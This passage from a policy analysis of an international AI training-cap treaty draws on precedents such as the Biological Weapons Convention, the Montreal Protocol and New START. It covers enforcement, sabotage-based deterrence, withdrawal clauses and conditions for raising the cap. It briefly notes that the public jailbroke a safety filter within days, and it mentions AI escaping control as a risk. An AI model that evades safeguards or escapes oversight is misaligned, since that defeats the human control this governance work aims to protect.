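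Liu was writing for himself, not for DeepSeek, but his reason for continuing is close to the one in the American employees' letter. Both describe pressure to keep up with competitors. A limit that applied equally to American companies would ease that pressure. To address his other concern, it would also have to allow cheap, openly available models below the cap.

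## Responding to violations

Some party will probably break an AI agreement eventually, and the best response depends on why. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on purpose. Russia missed an ozone deadline because it couldn't afford to meet it. China failed to stop its companies from making a banned chemical.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1980 the United States asked Moscow about the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but it could not disprove the Soviet explanation that contaminated meat was the cause.

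The United States then damaged its credibility with a weaker accusation. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins in Laos and Cambodia, where villagers had reported a "yellow rain". Many scientists later concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

Better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed weapons from plague and other diseases. The British and American governments complained to Mikhail Gorbachev in private because they also wanted his cooperation on German reunification and arms treaties. In January 1991 he let a joint team visit four sites. The hosts had removed equipment and evaded questions, but the visitors left convinced that the weapons programme was real.

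In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but they couldn't agree on terms for visiting military ones, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. American officials still accuse Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Quiet pressure produced some access, but the admission came only after a change of government.

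Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators drafted a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). It would have required states to declare their main biological facilities, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheating, since a small laboratory can make a weapon with ordinary equipment, and that visits would expose company secrets and research on defences. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating harder. The protocol might have failed even with US support, because several other states wanted it to loosen export controls.

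The Biological Weapons Convention's complaint procedure has been no more effective. In 2022, Russia became the first state to use it, complaining about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the Security Council refused to investigate. The US–Chinese Executive Council that MIRI proposes could become just as powerless, because each member could block action against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection on demand goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. An AI agreement could apply a similar rule to inspections and small penalties.

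### Russia's missed ozone deadline

Russia inherited the Soviet Union's CFC factories during an economic collapse. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor 1996) describes what happened after Russia asked in 1995 for five extra years to phase out the chemicals, on behalf of itself, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. The protocol's ten-member Implementation Committee treated the request as an admission that the five would break the rules, and split it into separate cases. The committee refused to change the rules for anyone. It told Russia, Belarus and Ukraine to submit plans for returning to compliance, then found their first plans inadequate and asked for more detail.

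The committee had leverage because Russia needed funding. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund that was paying for the conversions, wanted the committee's approval before it released more money. Russia had ignored repeated requests for data on its past use of the chemicals, but supplied the data once the committee refused to approve its plan without it.

The parties also restricted Russian exports of the chemicals to stop them from reaching other markets through neighbouring countries. Russia objected so strongly that the parties recorded the decision as a consensus with one country dissenting. Russia closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000, using foreign money. It took roughly the five years it had asked for, but under supervision.

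Victor concludes that discussion and publicity work better when they have a "hard" edge. In 16 cases, the committee invited governments to explain their persistent failure to report data, and about half of those it questioned supplied some data by the time of the meeting. Mauritania reported almost immediately after the parties threatened to cut off its money from the ozone fund. But neither the United States nor China would depend on an AI fund, so threatening to withhold money would work mainly on smaller states.

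Victor also warns against leaving the response to violations until after the main negotiations. Many developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol to avoid its trade bans. They did not know how they would comply, so they resisted strong penalties. The parties could agree only on a list of possible measures, which Victor thinks had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

### Banned CFC-11 from eastern China

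Scientists discovered the illegal CFC-11 by measuring the air at remote stations around the world. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues explain in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021) that the amount in the atmosphere fell by 0.8% a year between 2002 and 2012 but by only 0.5% a year between 2014 and 2018. The difference between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which pointed to a source in the north. The scientists calculated that emissions averaged 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, about 13,000 more than in 2002–2012.

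Stations in South Korea and Japan helped locate the source because they lie downwind of China. Emissions from eastern China rose by about 7,000 tonnes a year. This was about 60% of the global increase, though the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to all of it.

The measurements didn't identify the companies, but the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, did so by talking to executives. Its *Blowing It* (2018) presents evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and calls this common practice in the industry.

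China's first findings were much smaller. According to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the Chinese embassy in London said officials had investigated 19 foam companies and found CFC-11 at one, with six cases still open. They had also found two factories making CFCs. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reports that inspectors checked 1,172 companies and seized 30 tonnes of CFC-11 in two raids. That amount is less than half a percent of the extra 7,000 tonnes a year.

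China then improved its enforcement. By September 2019 it had trained 370 local officers, according to UNEP, and ten chemical producers had set up a hotline and a reward fund for people who reported illegal production. In 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. The crackdown may not explain all of this drop, because emissions of two chemicals associated with CFC-11 production had started to fall in 2016 and 2017, before the scandal broke. The improvement seems to have lasted. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found that emissions of CFC-12, one of those two chemicals, continued to fall, though this is only indirect evidence about CFC-11.

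The extra emissions began around 2013, but scientists did not report them until 2018. Chipperfield and colleagues expect the emissions to delay the ozone layer's recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years, so the late detection did little harm. Five years of undetected AI training could do far more damage.

### Matching the response to the cause

The Russian and Chinese cases suggest that penalties aren't always the best first response. Russia needed money and supervision, and China needed evidence of violations its own inspectors had missed. The Soviet government, however, was violating its commitments deliberately and would have used any help or extra time to continue.

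| Cause of the violation | Example in AI | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The government can't comply | A poor country lacks the staff to find and register its chips | Money and experts, with a timetable and regular checks |
| It can't control its companies | A developer hides a training run from its own government | A short deadline to stop the run and punish the company, then an independent check |
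| It won't comply | A government trains a model in secret | Inspection on demand, then penalties that increase until it stops |

A government could rarely excuse breaking the training cap itself by saying it was unable to comply. Russia had to replace equipment before it could do without CFCs, but a government can obey a compute cap by leaving chips idle or using them for something else. The parties could be patient about late paperwork and still demand that a forbidden training run stop immediately.

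Outsiders often can't tell at first why a violation has happened. How a government behaves after the first complaint gives some evidence, especially whether it lets others check its explanation. But a government could blame a company for a project the government itself had ordered. In China's case, anyone with air measurements could see whether the crackdown had worked. AI inspectors would need access to the company's records, staff and other data centres to be as confident.

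### What 224 studies found about enforcement

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) used a method from medical research that combines the results of many studies. Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 gave enough detail to be combined, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which shows how far a result is from zero compared with its margin of error, then compared results across treaty subjects and types.

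Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other areas, including security and the environment, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions and expulsion were the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

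One weakness of these results, common in research on compliance, is that states may accept penalties only in treaties they already plan to keep. Enforcement would then look effective even if it changed nothing. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), part of an earlier debate about this problem, accepts that it is real but argues that a treaty can attract willing states and still change what they do.

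A Z-statistic also doesn't measure the size of an effect, since a tiny effect can score highly in a large study. In one odd result that suggests further problems, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects of any treaty, including more child labour. Almost every country has joined it, so researchers have hardly any non-members to compare with.

Averages can also hide a success like the Montreal Protocol, which has ended more than 99% of production of the chemicals it controls, according to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024). For AI, the biggest gap is that Hoffman's team excluded treaties between only two countries, including the US–Soviet missile treaties, the closest precedents for a limit between two rivals.

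The synthesis is therefore modest evidence for writing penalties into an AI agreement. It isn't evidence against inspections, because parties can't penalise a violation nobody has found.

### Warnings and inspections on demand

States would usually respond first with a private warning that gives the accused government a day or two to explain. A warning is easy to issue, and it gives a government that has lost control of a company the chance to act before the dispute becomes public. It also gives a guilty government time to hide evidence, so inspectors should be able to enter the site while they wait for the explanation.

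Inspection matters so much because most alarms could be false. Suppose that in a given year there is a 2% chance that a rival is secretly breaking the cap. A monitoring method catches 90% of violations but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

0.02 × 0.9 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

Nearly three out of four alarms would be false. If a second, independent method with the same error rates also indicates a breach, the probability of a real breach rises to 87%. Parties should therefore get a second kind of evidence before they impose a serious penalty. Refusing to admit inspectors should itself count as a breach, because otherwise a guilty government could escape penalties by keeping them out.

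### Cutting off chips

The parties could respond to a confirmed breach by stopping chip deliveries to the violator. This would hurt a state that expected to compete for years, because at recent growth rates the world's computing power almost doubles in six months, and a state without new chips would quickly fall behind. But stopping deliveries wouldn't halt a training run already under way, and it wouldn't worry a government that expected the run to give it a decisive lead.

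The threat would also be stronger against China than against the United States, which already has most of the world's AI compute and whose companies design most AI chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory stop supplying American companies, but they depend on the United States for their security. China would probably want to be able to withhold critical minerals from the United States if it violated the agreement.

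### Resuming training in response

If one power breaks the cap, the other could resume training too. In the earlier example with two states, training alone was worth 10, and a disaster, with probability *q*, cost each state 100. Suppose the rival notices the violation early enough to cancel the advantage with probability *r*. The violator then expects

10(1 − *r*) − 100*q*

Cheating leaves a state worse off if *r*, the chance that its rival responds in time, is greater than 1 − 10*q*, where *q* is the state's estimate of the risk of disaster. A government that puts this risk at 2% will be deterred only if its rival has more than an 80% chance of responding in time. At 5%, the chance must be above 50%. The rival's threat to respond is believable because, in this example, a state always does better by training once the other has started.

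However, the example assumes that a second training run adds no danger. If each run could cause a disaster by itself, resuming training would punish the violator by putting everyone at greater risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

The parties could reduce this danger by limiting the response. The injured side might train only as much as the violator had, and stop when the violator let inspectors in. It could also prepare for training without starting, which would put some pressure on the violator at much less risk.

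### Sabotage and military force

Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. They compare this with past interventions against states that broke arms control agreements. The wording could cover anything from a cyberattack to an air strike.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a strategy based on threats of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI, so each would sabotage the other's project if it came close. A state could begin with spying and covert interference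 in a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to physical attacks. They think this threat already exists because data centres are easy to damage. They want governments to explain these steps of escalation to each other in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

An advantage of the strategy is that it doesn't require rivals to trust each other, but it resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A government retaliates with nuclear weapons after an attack that everyone can see, whereas here it would have to strike first, based on a guess about what a rival's training run might produce. The calculation above shows how often such a guess could be wrong.

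An attack on a data centre could also escalate. American and Chinese data centres serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, so the victim might not believe that the attacker wanted only to stop a training run. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but some historians still think the 1981 bombing pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret weapons programme.

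Governments that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide and protect their data centres, which would make inspection harder. Sabotage would also have a doubtful legal basis, because the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and no treaty can override it.

The MIRI draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, which would make force especially risky. A company that miscounted its training compute could give a rival grounds for an attack. If an agreement mentions force at all, it should reserve it for runs far above the cap, and only when inspectors have confirmed the run or a government refuses to let them see it. Even then, the threat would be more believable against a small state with one large data centre than against either of the two powers.

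### Whether any response would be fast enough

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, an inspection on demand can take 8.5 days from the first notice to the end of the visit. Suppose inspectors add up a site's computation once a week, then need an inspection on demand to confirm a breach, and leaders take another week to agree on a response. The response would begin up to 22.5 days after the forbidden run started.

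The table shows how much of the run would then be left, again assuming the chips run at 40% of their top speed. A one-gigawatt data centre could hold about a million H100s.

| Size of run | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Finished after 3 days | Finished after 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 days left | Finished after 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Almost 9 months left | 6 days left |

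In five of the six cases, the run would be over or within a week of finishing, so sanctions would probably come too late to stop it. Deterrence could still work if the violator expected to suffer afterwards. The other parties could also try to limit what it gained, since a government needs many chips to run a finished model on a large scale. But Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more intrusive inspections.

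The parties could save most of the 22.5 days by replacing the weekly check with continuous monitoring and stationing inspectors permanently at the site, where they could investigate within hours. The agreement could also let inspectors order a pause while they investigated. The owner would then lose a few hours of computing if the alarm was false, and leaders wouldn't have to decide anything until the facts were clearer. The host government could refuse to pause, but the other side would learn of the refusal on the first day.

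None of this would help with a hidden data centre, where the parties might learn of a run only after it had finished. To gain time, they would have to keep the number of hidden chips so small that a dangerous run would take months or years.

Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option for declared sites. If the parties dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough. Keeping most chips in small groups with slow connections would be a compromise. A violator would have to rewire the building before starting a large run, giving inspectors a chance to see the work in progress.

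## Adjusting the limits, leaving and ending the agreement

An AI agreement would have to change even if every party complied with it. A fixed compute cap weakens as algorithms improve, so the parties would need to lower it to keep the same protection. If researchers learned to control stronger systems, the parties would want to raise the cap. The agreement should also specify how a state can leave and when the limits end.

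### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

Parties to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) must review their controls at least every four years. At least a year before each review, they appoint panels of experts on science, the environment, technology and economics, which must report within a year.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limit on a chemical it already covers by making an adjustment. If they can't reach consensus, they vote by the same rule as on the ozone fund, which lets neither the developing countries nor the others impose a change. An adjustment binds every party, even those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. DeSombre, in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, considers this radical because it avoids some of the main difficulties of changing a treaty.

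Adding new chemicals or new kinds of rules to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment. The protocol's parent treaty, the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, sets the procedure for amendments and a separate one for technical annexes.

| Procedure | What it can change | Whom it binds | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Limits on chemicals already covered | Every party | Six months after official notice |
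| Technical annex | Scientific, technical and administrative details | Every party that doesn't object within six months | Six months after official notice |
| Amendment | Almost anything, including new chemicals | Only parties that ratify it | After enough parties have ratified it |

In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments and an amendment on the same day. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) took effect after about eight months, and the amendment after 25 months.

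The parties to the Montreal Protocol used adjustments to turn its original 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out, first due by 2000 and then moved up to 1996. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven rounds of adjustments, the latest in 2018.

An adjustment can bind a country internationally without changing its own law. In 1990 the US Congress therefore told the environmental regulator to speed up the American phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals whenever the Montreal Protocol's schedule became faster. A national law implementing an AI agreement would need a similar instruction. In 2006 an American appeals court refused to enforce a different kind of decision by the protocol's parties, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. It said that treating the decision as binding law would raise constitutional problems.

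### Whether a review cycle could keep up with AI

Even at its fastest, the Montreal cycle takes about 20 months. The experts need up to a year, and the new limit takes effect about eight months after the vote. The table shows how many times more effective training under a fixed cap would become over various intervals, using three of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Time between changes | Progress 3-fold a year | Progress 6-fold a year | Progress 10-fold a year |
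|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 81 | 1,296 | 10,000 |
| 20 months | 6 | 20 | 46 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Changing the cap every three months would work well, but governments can't renegotiate a treaty that often, so the agreement could instead lower the cap automatically. Halving it about every five months would offset sixfold yearly progress. Even a schedule based on a bad estimate would help. If the parties planned for threefold progress and the true rate was tenfold, the cap would weaken by a factor of 3.3 a year, compared with 10 for a fixed cap.

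A technical body could then correct the schedule and update the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, the list of approved training techniques and the rules for counting operations. These are mostly questions of measurement. How much risk to accept is a political question, and a government that lost a vote on it might leave the agreement. The agreement could therefore let the body change the yearly rate of reduction within a fixed range, but have the parties decide on any increase in the cap.

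The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that opposed governments can agree on technical updates. Its members can change the lists of controlled chemicals without ratification. In November 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had been used to poison a former Russian spy in England the year before. Russia and a group of Western states had each proposed additions, and the members adopted versions of both proposals. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning, which would be much too slow for AI.

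Until the parties changed the voting rule in 1990, an adjustment put to a vote needed the support of countries responsible for at least half of the parties' total consumption, according to a UNEP text. If an AI agreement weighted votes by computing power, the United States could block any change by itself, but China could not. In practice, though, both would have to agree to change the cap. An automatic reduction would be useful because neither could stop it just by refusing to negotiate.

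### How states have left earlier treaties

Most arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The party must explain its decision, but the clause hardly restricts withdrawal because each government judges for itself whether its interests are endangered.

| Treaty | Notice required | Must the state give a reason? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
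| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years, ending no earlier than December 1936 | No | Japan, in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| NPT | Three months | Yes | North Korea, in 1993 (suspended) and 2003 |
| ABM Treaty | Six months | Yes | United States, in 2001 |
| Montreal Protocol | One year, after four years of membership | No | None |
| New START | Three months | Yes | None; Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |

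Finke also surveys these treaties but gets some details wrong. He wrongly gives the NPT's notice period as six months. He says the naval treaty had a minimum duration of around 14 years and that Japan gave notice at the end of "the 24-year period", but Japan gave notice almost 13 years after signing. The Montreal Protocol has its own withdrawal article, although Finke describes its terms as inherited from the Vienna Convention.

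George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and the next day Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to ban land-based missiles with several warheads. The six months' notice gave Russia reasonable protection, because nobody could build a useful missile defence in that time. The United States installed its first interceptors in Alaska only in 2004. The same notice period would give less protection under an agreement on AI training, because a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month.

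North Korea's case shows how a state can exploit a vague clause. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the following day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Other members have never agreed on whether this was valid. North Korea had already expelled the inspectors, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

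An AI agreement should require a state that suspends its notice of withdrawal to start the full notice period again if it later decides to leave. It should also keep the cap and the inspections in force until the notice period ends. Otherwise a government could announce its departure, shut out the inspectors and finish a large training run before its rivals were free to respond.

### How New START ended

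New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. It was due to expire in February 2021, and the two governments extended it two days before the deadline. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years.

Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia said it would still observe the limits, but inspections had already stopped, so the United States could no longer use them to check.

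Putin later offered to keep to the limits for a year after New START expired if the United States did the same. Trump called the idea "good", according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), but his government never formally replied. He wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than 50 years, as Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports.

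The next day, the Kremlin said both sides wanted to start talks as soon as possible. In late September its spokesman was still complaining that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In October Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi (An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí hạt nhân*, 2026).

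The American demand wasn't unreasonable, since China's arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020. But the United States could have pursued a wider treaty while the old limits continued. When the 1972 Interim Agreement on missiles expired in 1977, Washington and Moscow each said they would keep observing it during talks on a successor. In 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said it was hard to imagine an informal extension. An AI agreement should therefore keep its limits in force during talks on a successor, so that the parties don't have to arrange this when relations are bad.

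### Finke's conditions for raising the cap

Finke asks which conditions should let the parties raise a compute cap, since raising it far enough would amount to ending the agreement. He judges each possible condition by four criteria. Accuracy means that the condition is met only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to game it. Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether it has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind. The fourth criterion is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

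| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the cap stays until all agree to change it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
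| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later decision by a new body | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The grades are his own judgements, and some are doubtful. He rates the absence of incidents highly for verifiability, but notes that it can be unclear whether the AI, its user or its maker caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents deliberately. And a period without incidents under a low cap would provide little evidence about models that nobody had been allowed to train.

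A joint global project would remove much of the pressure to race, but it could become more powerful than any of its members. If the agreement let the cap rise only after a particular state joined the project, that state could keep the cap in place by staying out.

"Preparedness" covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with it. It is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but nobody knows how to define how much is enough. He describes tests of a filter meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful answers. Over 3,000 hours of testing, no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. If the parties had made passing the smaller test their condition for raising the cap, they would have raised it too early.

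Finke also considers proofs that a system can't cause certain harms, and methods that would explain its output in terms people understand. Researchers can't yet do either for a leading model. Because no existing test is good enough, he recommends that the agreement create an organisation to propose conditions over the following five years. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

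### Whether four months' notice is right

Finke would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. His example is a non-party that was far behind but has just bought enough chips to train a model at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The parties need to be free to train before it catches up. Construction takes 4 to 12 months, as mentioned earlier, so notice given when construction starts would end no later than the fastest project finishes.

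Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. Finke cites a study of 86 agreements in which only 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

His argument depends on the non-party still having to build a data centre. If it already had one with 100,000 H100s when a party gave notice, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the notice period ended, assuming 40% utilisation as before. That is 400 times the main cap in the MIRI draft.

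| Non-party's position when notice is given | It can start training after | Head start once the party is free |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a one-gigawatt site on the planned schedule | 12 months | 8 months for the party |
| Building as fast as anyone has so far | 4 months | None |
| Chips already running | Immediately | 4 months for the non-party |

The head start may matter less than it seems. A party with a million H100s could match those four months of computation in 12 days, so the United States could probably catch up quickly, though a smaller party could not. If the non-party's model was dangerous enough to threaten everyone, training its own model would not make any party much safer.

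Shortening the notice period to a few weeks would deal with the worst case, but it would also make it easier for the United States or China to surprise the other. A government planning to leave could secretly prepare its data and software, then start training on the first permitted day. To avoid falling behind, its rival would need a long notice period, while a party facing a non-party would need a short one.

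The agreement could avoid this conflict by letting the parties respond to a non-party without leaving. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 did this with an "escalator clause". If ships built by an outside power endangered a party's security, that party could build more in proportion, and the others could do the same. An AI agreement could let all parties raise the cap once inspectors or intelligence agencies showed that a non-party was training above it. The inspections would continue, and withdrawal could require a year's notice. A single non-party could still cause everyone to train larger models, so the parties should first try to cut off its chip supply.

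Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no non-party could develop frontier AI, partly because he thinks the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty had a withdrawal clause, and Japan used it. Leaving out the clause might also fail to keep states in the agreement. Under the treaty rules most states accept, a fundamental change of circumstances can justify leaving only if the parties didn't foresee it. Finke thinks the rise of a capable non-party might qualify, but that seems unlikely, because parties that had agreed on trade measures against non-parties would have foreseen it. A government that felt threatened would then have to break the agreement openly or stay in it against its will, and many governments would refuse to sign on those terms.

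### A fixed date or a safety condition

Governments would find a fixed end date the easiest to accept, because they would know how much they were giving up and nobody could argue about whether the date had arrived. But if companies expected the limits to end after five years, they could spend the final year building data centres and preparing large training runs. With billions of dollars at stake, they would then lobby against any extension. Finke warns that the parties might have to restrict these preparations too, which would be harder to enforce.

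A safety condition would give companies a better incentive, because they could train larger models sooner if they solved the safety problem. Scher and colleagues propose conditions of this kind, including a scientific consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. But a government that expected to win a renewed race would be inclined to find the condition met, and its rival to find it unmet. If both had to agree, the cap might stay for decades after it had stopped being useful. Some people would accept that risk, but a government that expects large benefits from AI might not sign.

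An expert council could reduce this problem by answering narrower questions. Experts asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction over 25 years would disagree widely, and governments might reject their answer. Governments would more easily accept a finding on whether a particular method had passed a particular test. But the parties would still have to decide whether passing the test was enough.

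Deferring the decision on conditions for raising the limits is sensible because the parties would know more after several years of research under the cap. The ozone treaties are a precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed states to research, and they agreed on limits two years later. Finke would impose the limits immediately and postpone only the conditions for raising them, which suits AI better because delaying the limits could be dangerous.

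The weakness of his plan is that if the parties can't agree on conditions after five years, the limits end unless they agree to extend them. A government that wanted to resume training would only have to block both the conditions and the extension. The limits would then in effect end on a fixed date, and companies would prepare for it.

The NPT handled this better by requiring a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period, with no option to end it. An AI agreement could adopt Finke's five-year deadline but extend the cap automatically, two years at a time, until the parties agreed on conditions for raising it. A government that wanted to train larger models sooner would have to give notice and publicly explain why. The US Congress might dislike a commitment with no end date, but a clear right to withdraw could make it easier to accept.

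However the parties decide to end the limits, they should raise the cap in steps. If they removed it all at once, a company with a million H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's main cap a thousandfold within a month. Three tenfold increases, six months apart, would raise the cap to that level a year after the first. The parties could test the new models after each step and stop raising the cap if the models proved harder to control than expected.
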